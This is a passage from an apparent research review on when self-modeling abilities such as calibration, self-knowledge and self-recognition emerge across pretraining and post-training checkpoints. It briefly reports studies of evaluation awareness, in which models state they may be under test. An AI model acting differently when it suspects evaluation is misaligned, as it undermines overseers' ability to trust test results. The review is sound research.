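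The researchers compared the onset rankings of every pair of models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average over the 45 pairs was .81. The lowest, .64, was between OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 410M, which differ greatly in size and training data. Copying and simple pronoun questions came first, followed by changing letter case, word forms such as plurals, and translation. Harder reasoning and most composite tasks came last.

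With a correlation of .81, two models will disagree about the order of roughly one pair of tasks in five, if the ranks behave like those of two normally distributed variables. These disagreements should mostly involve tasks with similar onsets. So even if self-modeling abilities follow the same general pattern as these tasks, a few that appear close together could appear in a different order in different models.

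The agreement also depends on the type of threshold. Liu and colleagues compared four definitions of onset across 36 pairs of models:

| Definition of onset | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% correct | .86 | .60 | .96 |
| 80% correct at three checkpoints in a row | .79 | .60 | .96 |
| 50% of the model's best score | .53 | .09 | .87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | .50 | .08 | .77 |

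Their explanation is that a weak model can reach a relative threshold without being able to do the task. If a model's best score is 10%, it reaches 80% of that score at 8%. Some of the tasks have only 10 or 20 questions, so one or two lucky answers could determine the date assigned to an ability.

Absolute thresholds may slightly overstate the agreement between models. Tasks that a model never learned went into a single group at the end of its ranking, so a task that neither model learned counts as agreement, even though nobody knows when either would have learned it.

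In 54 of 76 cases, composite tasks appeared after both of their components or tied with them, as expected. In 19 cases the composite appeared before one component (a "weak inversion"), and in 3 it appeared before both (a "strong inversion"). All three strong inversions involved the task of giving the first letter of a text. Checkpoints were tens of billions of tokens apart, so some ties could hide further inversions.

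None of the tasks concerns the model itself, but the method carries over to self-modeling abilities, as does the finding that models with different data and sizes can learn skills in a similar order. The order of the basic skills probably carries over too. That order limits how early a self-modeling test can work, because a model that cannot yet extract a fact from a passage will not answer questions about its own behavior.

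Self-modeling abilities may not appear in as regular an order. The French word for "hello" is the same for every model at every checkpoint, and the training data contains it many times. The right answer to "Do you know the capital of Mongolia?" depends on the model and changes when it learns the capital, so training data cannot contain a current list of what the model knows. The study also ended before post-training, when some of these abilities may appear.

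### Shared phases of pretraining

Other studies find common patterns at a more basic level. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints. Early in training, the models' word probabilities followed how common each word is. Later they followed how often the word comes after the preceding word, then after the preceding two words, and so on. Transformers (the usual architecture), Mamba and RWKV all went through these phases. When all three were trained on the same data in the same order, their word probabilities correlated at .93 or more from step 80 onward, across architectures and random seeds.

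Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of different sizes learned four simple tasks after similar numbers of tokens, and that beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn them any faster. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The components that copy the correct name emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the task. If self-modeling abilities behaved the same way, small models could help predict when to test large ones, but these four tasks are far simpler than self-modeling.

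Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested whether the order of the phases depends on the order of the training data. They sorted the same texts in different ways, for example by how common their words are or how early people learn them. They trained models of 14M to 1B parameters and divided each run into phases based on 14 statistics of the weights. The phases came in the same sequence whatever the data order, though models spent different amounts of time in each. However, some of these statistics, such as the overall size of the weights, may change in much the same way in any run. The result is more informative about the mechanics of training than about what the models could do.

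van der Wal and colleagues likewise found highly consistent phases across seeds and sizes, apart from a few outlier runs.

The study by Rivière and colleagues is closer to self-modeling, because it concerns what someone knows. Their models had to predict where a character would look and also report facts of the story, such as where the object was at the end. Success at reporting facts generally came earlier than success on false beliefs. This order makes sense, since one has to know where an object is to recognize that someone is wrong about it. But the Pythia models stayed at chance on the belief task at every size, and only OLMo 2 7B and 13B clearly improved. The evidence for the order therefore comes from two closely related models, and it concerns the beliefs of characters rather than those of the model.

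### How much agreement is enough

Three abilities can appear in six different strict orders (3 × 2 × 1). If all six are equally likely, the chance that a second model has the same order as the first is 1/6. The chance that four independent models all share an order is (1/6)³ = 1/216, or about 0.5%. Such agreement would be good evidence against coincidence. If researchers had predicted the order beforehand, the first model would have to match as well, and the chance would be 1/1,296.

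| Number of models, all with the same order | Two abilities | Three abilities | Four abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/24 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/36 | 1/576 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/216 | 1/13,824 |

Partial agreement between models is much weaker evidence of a common order than full agreement. With three abilities, at least three of four models would share an order by chance almost 10% of the time (21/216). Tied onsets shouldn't count as agreement, because the abilities might have arrived in different orders between the same two checkpoints.

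The calculation assumes that the models are independent, and four independent models are hard to find. Only OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus have suitable checkpoints from post-training, and the two OLMo models come from the same institute. Even if all three count as independent, the probability that they would agree perfectly by chance is 1/36, or about 3%.

The assumption that all orders are equally likely is also doubtful. If the calibration test is easy and the self-prediction test is hard, calibration will tend to appear first in any model. Suppose this gives one of the six orders a probability of 60% and each of the others 8%. Four independent models would then all show the same order about 13% of the time. A low probability of chance agreement makes coincidence unlikely, but the order could still reflect the difficulty of the tests. To check this, researchers can use an easy and a hard test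 for each ability and see whether the earlier ability still appears first when it is measured with its hard test and the later ability with its easy test.

### Changing the training stages

Even a perfectly consistent order cannot show that one ability is a prerequisite for another. Skipping a training stage provides better evidence. Suppose that ability A normally appears at SFT and ability B at DPO, and researchers apply DPO directly to the base model:

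| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| B appears without A | A is not a prerequisite for B |
| Both appear | Neither needs SFT, but B may still need A |
| A appears without B | A alone is not enough, and B may need something else from SFT |
| Neither appears | B may need A, or both may need something else from SFT |

Researchers therefore need to measure both abilities after skipping SFT, because testing B alone can show that B doesn't need SFT, but not which other abilities B needs.

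If neither A nor B appears, researchers can train the model narrowly on A and then repeat DPO. If B then appears, that is evidence that B depends on A, especially if an equal amount of unrelated training doesn't have the same effect.

Skipping a stage can also change what the next stage does. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews experiments that applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. Without SFT, reinforcement learning raised both the share of problems the model solved on one attempt and the share it solved at least once in many attempts. After SFT, reinforcement learning mainly concentrated the model's answers on solutions it could already find. So B could fail to appear after a skipped stage because the later stage worked differently.

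Reordering the stages provides a similar test. Suppose ability A appears at DPO and ability B at RLVR in OLMo 3. Apertus 1.5 puts reinforcement learning before DPO, so if B appears during its reinforcement learning while A is still absent, A is not a prerequisite for B. Researchers can also lengthen a stage. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares OLMo 3 32B Think with version 3.1, which differs only in having about three more weeks of RLVR. The newer model was about twice as likely to state that it might be in a test. If the threshold for counting this ability as present is high, its onset could depend on how long the developer continued RLVR.

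### Studies of more than one self-modeling ability

No published study appears to have used a single protocol to determine when two or more self-modeling abilities appear in one model across pretraining and post-training. The closest is the fine-tuning study in which Yax and colleagues followed two forms of self-assessment in ten models with 3B to 14B parameters.

The models learned to predict, before answering, how likely they were to get a multiple-choice question right. The researchers then checked what the predictions followed. One possibility was accuracy, the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The other was output consistency, which measures how strongly the model favors any one option:

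consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

Here M is the number of options and H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option gets all the probability. Consistency can differ sharply from accuracy. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the three others, its consistency is .88 but its accuracy is .01.

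On science and medical questions, the predictions first followed consistency. They later followed accuracy, but only on the training questions. On new topics they continued to follow consistency, so the models remained confident about wrong answers they gave consistently. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the predictions followed consistency only very briefly before they followed accuracy.

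Yax and colleagues interpret consistency as a first-person signal, since it comes from the model's own state. They interpret the accuracy signal, which appears later, as third-person knowledge, since an observer could also learn it from the model's record. The same order is plausible for pretraining, but the experiment cannot establish it because the models had all finished pretraining and were trained directly on their own accuracy, which never happens in ordinary pretraining.

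The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) mentions limited evidence that models learn to describe their own behavior "early on in training". That evidence is about models trained to show particular behaviors, so it doesn't date the ability within a normal training run.

Other studies test several abilities, but only in finished models. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested whether models could use their own confidence and anticipate their own answers. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong evidence of both. But newer models differ from older ones in size, data and post-training, so the order in which abilities appear across releases could differ from the order within a single training run.

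Combining separate studies of the same model isn't a good way to establish the order in which abilities appear. In OLMo 3 32B, Heidari and colleagues found evaluation awareness in the base model, while G. and Lindsey found that the model treated its own text differently only from SFT onward. These results don't establish that evaluation awareness comes first, because the first comes from a probe and the second from the model's output probabilities, and a probe might have found self-recognition earlier.

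Li and colleagues' benchmark would be a good starting point for a joint study because it already tests calibration, knowledge of one's own limits and self-recognition, though they ran it on 18 finished models. In the self-recognition test, the model is given an original text and a continuation and must pick the one it more likely wrote. Researchers could run all three tests on the fifteen OLMo 3 checkpoints, using answer probabilities instead of written replies. For calibration and knowledge of limits, they would need to replace any score that a model can earn by always giving the same answer. They could measure how often the model is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, which is 50% for any model that always gives the same confidence.

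## Measuring whether answer probabilities are calibrated

A language model computes probabilities from the first step of training, so researchers can test calibration at any checkpoint by using the probability the model assigns to its answer as its confidence. They don't have to ask the model about itself. Calibration is therefore the self-modeling ability whose first appearance in training is easiest to identify. It is also the easiest to overrate, because a model with no knowledge can be well calibrated.

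### Calibration error, Brier score and AUC

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence p:

P(the answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers put answers with similar confidence into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

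ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. The table shows 100 answers from an overconfident model.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .2 to .4 | 20 | .30 | 5 | .25 | .05 | .01 |
| .4 to .6 | 30 | .50 | 12 | .40 | .10 | .03 |
| .8 to 1 | 50 | .90 | 35 | .70 | .20 | .10 |

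The ECE is .01 + .03 + .10 = .14.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If every answer in the table has exactly the average confidence of its bin, the Brier score is .24.

AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If every right answer is paired with every wrong one, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. An AUC of .5 is chance and 1 is perfect; the example's is .70.

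Three imaginary checkpoints, tested on questions with four options, show why one measure isn't enough:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25% confident | 25% | 0 | .19 | .50 |
| Always 60% confident | 25% | .35 | .31 | .50 |
| 90% confident on half the questions and 30% on the rest, and right that often | 60% | 0 | .15 | .81 |

The first checkpoint is guessing, but it has a perfect ECE because it spreads its probability evenly over the options. Only the third checkpoint's confidence helps to find its errors. The Brier score partly reflects this difference, but it also depends on accuracy. A checkpoint that is always 50% confident and right half the time scores .25, which is worse than the guessing checkpoint's .19. Researchers who compare checkpoints should therefore report accuracy, ECE and AUC together.

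The ECE can mislead in two other ways. If a model is always 100% confident, its ECE equals its error rate, so the ECE falls as the model learns more, even though its confidence never becomes informative. Pooling checkpoints can hide miscalibration. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two checkpoints that are always 60% confident, one right 50% of the time and the other 70%. Each has an ECE of .10, but the pooled answers have an ECE of 0.

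### Calibration during pretraining

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tracked calibration through the training of Pythia-1.4B. They tested checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, at doubling intervals from step 2,000, and at the final step, 143,000.

In the simplest test, the model predicted the next token at a random position in ordinary text. Accuracy and calibration both improved very early. After that, accuracy kept rising while the ECE stayed low, so the model was well calibrated long before it was good at the task. This may be because of an early phase, found by Michaelov and colleagues, in which the model's probabilities follow how common each word is. If "the" makes up 5% of all words and the model gives it a probability of 5% everywhere, that probability is right on average even though it doesn't depend on context.

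Another test measured predictions of the first token of a name in a Wikipedia sentence. Before step 1,000, accuracy was almost zero at every level of confidence. Calibration then improved much more than it did on ordinary text.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing while calibration kept improving. The researchers saw the same pattern across the eight Pythia sizes, and the larger models' confidence was lower and varied less. They suggest that larger models may be "more aware of their own capability", but a model that is guessing can also reduce its ECE just by moving all its confidences toward 25%, like the first imaginary checkpoint. We could distinguish these explanations using AUC but not ECE.

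The expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU rose again at the last checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause, but the rise could also be noise, since it appears at only one checkpoint in a single run.

Wang and colleagues tested much later checkpoints of OLMo 3, at 40%, 50%, 90% and 100% of pretraining. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with open answers, the 7B model had an average ECE of .069 and an AUC of .884. The 32B model's AUC was .903. Both models were well calibrated, and their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones. However, the figures combine the four checkpoints, so they don't show when the AUC first rose above chance.

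### Why predicting tokens could calibrate meanings

A multiple-choice answer is a single token, but the same answer to an open question can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Pretraining doesn't explicitly train a model to be calibrated about meanings, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why this calibration should emerge anyway.

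They sample 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning. The model's confidence is the share of the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", it is 70%. The underlying probability of a meaning k, given a question x, is the sum of the probabilities of all texts z with that meaning:

π_x(k) = Σ p(z | x), over all z that mean k

Now suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability of the actual text). The part of this loss that depends on how the model divides its probability between its top answer and everything else is:

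−(.6 ln .7 + .4 ln .3) = .696

If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, this would fall:

−(.6 ln .6 + .4 ln .4) = .673

This correction would multiply the probability of every text with the top meaning by about .64, then rescale all probabilities to add up to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind can reduce its loss.

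The next assumption is that pretraining finds any correction the model can easily learn. This is plausible, since training would otherwise leave an easy improvement unused, but only weaker versions have been proved.

It remains to explain when the correction is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start correcting at the first token, before there is an answer to classify. Let g be the probability that the answer will end up having the top meaning if the model writes a particular token next. With a correction factor c, the new probability of that token is proportional to:

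old probability × (1 − g + c × g)

If the token "Paris" almost always leads to a Paris answer, g is close to 1, and the token's probability is multiplied by about .64. If "The" leads to a Paris answer 70% of the time, the multiplier is about .75. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can do this calculation given the values of g. Computing g is the difficult part, because the model must anticipate its own answer, though it doesn't need to know the right one.

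This theory leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer immediately, because they can often anticipate what they will say. Chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, can break calibration, because the model may not know in advance where the reasoning will lead. Reinforcement learning and DPO can break it too, because they don't minimize cross-entropy. The theory doesn't cover questions unlike the training data.

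Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident. Suppose answer A is right for 60% of some type of question and answer B for the other 40%, and the model can't tell these questions apart. If it chooses A with probability p, cross-entropy is lowest at p = .6. With a reward of 1 for each right answer, the expected reward is .6p + .4(1 − p) = .4 + .2p, which is highest at p = 1. The model then always chooses A, so its confidence is 100% but its accuracy is 60%.

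### Testing the three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5B to 72B parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Size made little difference, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. In contrast, Zhu and colleagues found lower calibration errors in larger Pythia models, but they measured confidence in single tokens.

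Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one comparison of three models derived from Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained with SFT were better calibrated than a version trained with both SFT and DPO. This fits the theory, since SFT also minimizes cross-entropy.

Chain-of-thought broke calibration on math problems. Base models became underconfident because their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples. For example, if 30 of 50 samples reach the same answer and such answers are nearly always right, the confidence is 60% and the accuracy is close to 100%. Post-trained models that used chain-of-thought were underconfident on easier math problems and overconfident on harder ones.

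The most direct test measured whether models could learn to predict, from the question alone, how their own answers would be distributed over meanings. Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes were trained to do this with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Models that learned to predict more accurately were also better calibrated. The result supports the proposed mechanism, but it is a correlation, and the training may have created some of the ability being tested.

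### How post-training changes calibration

Zhu and colleagues also studied post-training, starting from the base model LLaMA-7B. They trained it on instructions and responses from either Alpaca, which a GPT model generated, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Calibration generally got worse, and continued to worsen with more training. Alpaca worsened it more than OpenAssistant did, possibly because Alpaca's responses are less varied. Training with LoRA worsened calibration much less than training all the weights. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass through the data, but its calibration then deteriorated.

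They then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained here on responses ranked by GPT-4, scores the first model's answers. RLHF did not significantly worsen calibration further. This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless to calibration in general, because the model was already poorly calibrated and the researchers used LoRA for this stage, which had also limited the damage from instruction tuning.

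More recent results are less reassuring. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The ECE of LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from .018 to .262, and that of Qwen3-8B from .042 to .400. They also followed Tülu 3, a model built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, through its post-training stages and counted answers with at least 95% confidence:

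| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

The last column follows from the other two. In a calibrated model, at most 5% of these answers would be wrong. The base model met this standard. The model after SFT did not, and each later stage raised the error rate further.

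The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact figures. Huang and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 55.3% for the LLaMA-3.1-8B base model, but 32.1% and 48.6% on the two sets of questions that make up the total. These figures can't all be correct, because the overall accuracy must fall between the other two.

Their conclusion that changes to the weights cause most of the increase in confident errors is also doubtful. Given the same plain prompts as its base model, the post-trained LLaMA-3-8B made 108 confident errors. It made 637 in its chat format, and the base model made 18. By simple subtraction, the weights account for only about 15% of the increase in LLaMA-3-8B, 34% in Qwen3-8B and 51% in Mistral-7B, so the chat format clearly matters. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a related finding that instruction-tuned models are more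 confident in an answer that appears as their own than in the same answer from a user.

Confidence also rises within a stage. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that during RLVR training of Qwen3-8B, average confidence on competition math problems increased from about .88 to above .98. Accuracy improved, but calibration got worse.

Two studies of SFT seem to contradict the 2023 result. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same tasks with SFT, DPO or GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. SFT reduced the ECE from .163 to .034 and raised the AUC from .806 to .879. GRPO reduced the ECE only to .135 and left the AUC almost unchanged at .809. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found a similar contrast in three sizes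 of Qwen3. Both groups attribute most of the small improvement in ECE after GRPO to higher accuracy and report that the models were still overconfident.

| Study | Starting model | After SFT | After preference or reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B base | Generally worse | RLHF: no clear further change |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral-7B base | Better calibrated than after DPO | DPO: clearly miscalibrated |
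| Huang and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B base | More confident errors | DPO and RLVR: more at each stage |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ECE .163 | ECE .034 | GRPO: .135; DPO: .117 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, ECE .168 on commonsense questions | ECE .060 | GRPO: .148 |

The disagreement about SFT probably comes from differences in the starting models and training data. Xie and colleagues started with a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so they showed that SFT can repair calibration, but not that it can improve a base model's calibration. Like Yaldiz and colleagues, they also trained on the kinds of questions they later tested. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a base model on general instructions and tested it on other tasks. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also reports that SFT can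 significantly worsen calibration, and links this to less varied internal representations.

Both results are consistent with the theory, which applies when the questions are similar to the training data and no simple correction would further lower the model's loss on new text. Training for several passes on a small, narrow dataset can violate both conditions, because the model may learn to assign probabilities near 1 to the responses it has memorized and then assign probabilities that are too high to its answers to new questions.

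The disagreement about reinforcement learning is easier to settle. In one experiment with LoRA, RLHF did no further damage to calibration, but later studies found that DPO and RLVR worsened it or left models overconfident. Post-trained OLMo 2 7B may be another example, since *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) lists it among models with notably poor calibration. Researchers could test its post-training checkpoints to find which stage is responsible.

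A timeline of calibration therefore needs to record both when it appears and when it deteriorates. The model's information about which answers are right may last longer than its calibration. Huang and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Mistral-7B to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. In one of the later layers, the AUC was .78 for the base model and .79 after ten passes of DPO. The activations still contained information about which answers were wrong, but the output probabilities reflected it poorly.

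### Does calibration require a model of the self?

One could object that calibration is only a relationship between a model's outputs and the world. A table of past weather can give a well-calibrated chance of rain without containing any information about itself. Similarly, a language model could be calibrated by recognizing which questions are hard, without modeling itself.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues strengthens this objection. They assigned an earlier checkpoint's confidence in its own answers to later checkpoints' answers to the same questions. For OLMo 3 7B, the earlier checkpoint's confidence had an AUC of .832, compared with .884 for the later checkpoints' own confidence, but its ECE was better, at .033 compared with .069. Most questions are easy for both checkpoints or hard for both, so confidence can be well calibrated without reflecting what the current model knows.

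One possible reply is that, under the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, a model can be calibrated over meanings only if it can anticipate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. Those likelihoods are information about the model itself, since another model could answer the same question differently. This requirement would also explain why calibration fails when chain-of-thought makes the answer hard to foresee.

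The reply works better for open questions than for multiple choice. When the answer is a single token, the model already outputs that token's probability and doesn't need to anticipate anything. Even for open questions, an outsider might predict the model's answers equally well, so calibration is not evidence of privileged access. It also doesn't show that the model can report its confidence in words, which has to be tested separately.

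The theory also predicts that calibration over meanings will appear in pretraining at about the point where a checkpoint can easily learn to predict its own answers. Researchers could test this by repeating the LoRA experiment on a series of pretraining checkpoints, with the same small amount of training for each.

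## Measuring whether a model knows what it knows and can do

A model can be well calibrated just by recognizing which questions are hard. To know what it knows, it must also recognize which hard questions it can answer and which easy ones it can't. Knowing what it can do is a further step, because success at a task such as fixing a bug depends on many actions the model has yet to take. Checkpoint studies have found early signals that models know what they know, but most of their tests can't easily distinguish this from recognizing which questions are hard.

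### Hard questions and unknown answers

A model that judges only how hard a question is will look as if it knows its own limits, because the questions it can't answer are usually hard ones. Whether it can answer a particular question, however, depends on what it has learned. Few people know who directed the 1994 film *Sátántangó*, yet a model that has read about the film many times can still answer. Asked the easier question of what the capital of Australia is, a model may have learned "Sydney". Singh and colleagues mention research in which people's apparent insight into their own memory similarly came from cues such as how familiar a question felt.

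The simplest test, used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), asks the model for a fact in one prompt and whether it knows that fact in a separate prompt, then compares the answers. Separating the prompts prevents the model from judging its knowledge by looking at an answer it has already written, though it can still judge by how difficult the question is.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used probes to separate the two. They recorded the activations of three finished models of similar size (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) as each one read a question, before it answered. One probe used Llama's activations to predict whether Llama would be right, and another used Gemma's activations to predict the same thing. If Llama's activations contain information about what Llama in particular knows, the first probe should do better.

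On the full set of questions, a model's own activations usually didn't predict whether it would answer correctly any better than another model's activations did. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems, so a probe that predicts whether Gemma will answer correctly also predicts quite well whether Llama will. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations gave better predictions in every factual comparison, by about 5%, but gave no advantage on math problems.

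The size of the factual gap is hard to interpret. During training, the Gemma-based probe could learn that signs of Gemma's knowledge predict Llama's success, but on the selected questions they predict Llama's failure. The selection therefore puts the Gemma-based probe at a disadvantage. However, it can only have this effect if activations contain information specific to one model, so the result is still evidence of such information for facts.

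The difference between facts and math makes sense. By the time a model has read a factual question, it may already have retrieved the answer or failed to, but its success on a math problem depends on steps it hasn't taken yet.

### Early signals of known facts in Pythia

The earliest evidence from checkpoints comes from Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*. They gave models unfinished sentences about football players, movies, cities and songs, such as "The director of the movie Inception is". They then used a probe on the activations at the last word to predict whether the model "knew" the missing fact or had "forgotten" it.

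Testing single facts is stricter than testing whether a model has heard of a movie. Gemma 2 2B knew some facts but not others for 1,865 of the 3,669 people, places and works in the data. A model could easily confuse recognizing a name with knowing facts about it, since the two seem to be separate processes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites evidence of a "do I know this entity?" mechanism that is separate from those that retrieve the facts.

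Tamoyan and colleagues tested Pythia-1.4B at every 5,000th training step, or every 10.5 billion tokens. On the untrained model, the probe did no better than the baseline. As the model trained, the probe's accuracy on the examples used to fit it rose quickly and leveled off, while its accuracy on new examples improved more gradually. The researchers conclude that the signal appears very early in training.

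The gain on new examples was small, however, even in the finished model:

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Probe accuracy | Gain | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | .822 | .822 | .000 | .551 |
| Pythia-1.4B | .803 | .831 | .028 | .842 |
| Pythia-6.9B | .746 | .827 | .081 | .857 |
| Pythia-12B | .674 | .794 | .120 | .846 |
| Gemma 2 2B | .509 | .820 | .311 | .896 |

The baseline is roughly the accuracy of always choosing the more common label. Pythia-1.4B had "forgotten" about 80% of the facts, so always predicting "forgotten" is right about 80% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. AUC, which measures how well the probe ranks known facts above forgotten ones, isn't affected by this imbalance. The probe's AUC of .842 shows a much stronger signal than its accuracy gain of 2.8 percentage points suggests.

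Tamoyan and colleagues report that the gain grows with model size, but the AUC hardly changes from 1.4B to 12B parameters. Most of the growth in the gain probably comes from the baseline, which falls because larger models have forgotten fewer of the facts. The gain could also rise during training as a model learns more facts, even if the signal stays equally clear. Computing the AUC at every checkpoint would therefore give a more reliable estimate of the onset than the accuracy curves.

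A more serious objection is that the researchers counted facts as "known" without checking whether the model gave the right answer. Instead, they used the probability it assigned to each token of that answer. A token counted as known if it was among the 500 most probable, forgotten if it was in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary, and neither if it was in between. Each fact took whichever label more of its tokens had.

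The top 500 is a generous standard, covering about 1% of Pythia's vocabulary. A model that knows only that a release year is a recent four-digit number might well put the right year in its top 500, and so count as knowing the year of a movie it has never read about. In that case, the probe might only be detecting which kinds of questions have few plausible answers.

The definition is also partly circular. The network computes its output probabilities from its activations, and the probe uses those activations to predict a label based on the output probabilities. The probe isn't given the right answer, so it can't work out the label directly, but it could still succeed by detecting whether the model is about to spread its probability widely or concentrate it on a few tokens. That is information about the model, but it doesn't amount to knowing whether the answer is right. Grading the answers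 each checkpoint gives would avoid both problems.

The probe's accuracy also depends on the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, it fell from .820 to .791 when the prompt started with an unrelated sentence, and to .650 when it started with other facts about the same person, place or work. A few-shot prompt could therefore hide the signal at some checkpoints.

### Contrast sets

If a model learns a fact between two checkpoints, its confidence on questions about that fact should rise, even though the questions are as hard as before. Wang and colleagues built a test from this idea. For each pair of checkpoints, they collected a "contrast set" of questions that one answered correctly and the other incorrectly. A method that assigns confidence by topic or difficulty gives both checkpoints the same confidence, so it can't identify which one is right.

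Exactly one of the two answers is right, so the researchers adjusted the confidences p₁ and p₂ to take this into account:

adjusted p₁ = p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

Confidences of 80% and 60%, for example, become 73% and 27%. If the two confidences are equal, both become 50%.

They tested pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and 32B and of Marin 8B. These are the results for OLMo 3 7B on TriviaQA:

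| Source of the confidence | AUC, all questions | AUC, contrast sets |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from an earlier checkpoint's own answers | .832 | .500 |
| An earlier checkpoint judging the later checkpoints' answers | .859 | .637 |
| Always higher for later checkpoints | .530 | .627 |
| Self-consistency | .884 | .733 |
| Training on earlier checkpoints | .880 | .748 |
| Training on the tested checkpoints | .890 | .795 |

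The copied confidence is the same for both checkpoints, so it must score .500 on the contrast sets. It still reaches an AUC of .832 on all questions, so a high AUC at one checkpoint is weak evidence that a model knows what it knows.

Self-consistency, the total probability of all versions of an answer with the same meaning, needs no extra training. Its score of .733 shows that the model's output probabilities follow changes in its knowledge. Part of this score could come from a general rise in confidence over training, since later checkpoints are more often right. To control for this, the researchers gave equal weight to questions the model had learned and questions it had started getting wrong. Self-consistency was then higher for the right answer in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The corresponding figures were 63% for Marin 8B and 68% for OLMo 3 32B.

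Contrast sets rule out difficulty as an explanation, but they don't rule out checking the answer. A predictor that can name Australia's capital can reject "Sydney" without any information about the model that gave that answer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a predictor trained on records of which questions several models got right, which also works for models it wasn't trained on. When Wang and colleagues tried it on the contrast sets, it did about as well on OLMo 3 7B as a predictor trained on the tested checkpoints. They think this is because it is built on Qwen3-8B and could answer many of the questions itself. It fell further behind on the two larger models, whose questions it could answer less often.

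### Transfer between checkpoints

The last two rows of the table come from models that Wang and colleagues trained to state their confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. They used LoRA, whose additional weights, called an adapter, can be attached to other checkpoints of the same model. They could then test whether an adapter trained at one point in pretraining still worked at another. For OLMo 3 7B, the AUC on all TriviaQA questions was:

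| | Tested after 10% of pretraining | Tested at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained after 10% | .860 | .870 |
| Adapter trained at the end | .671 | .885 |

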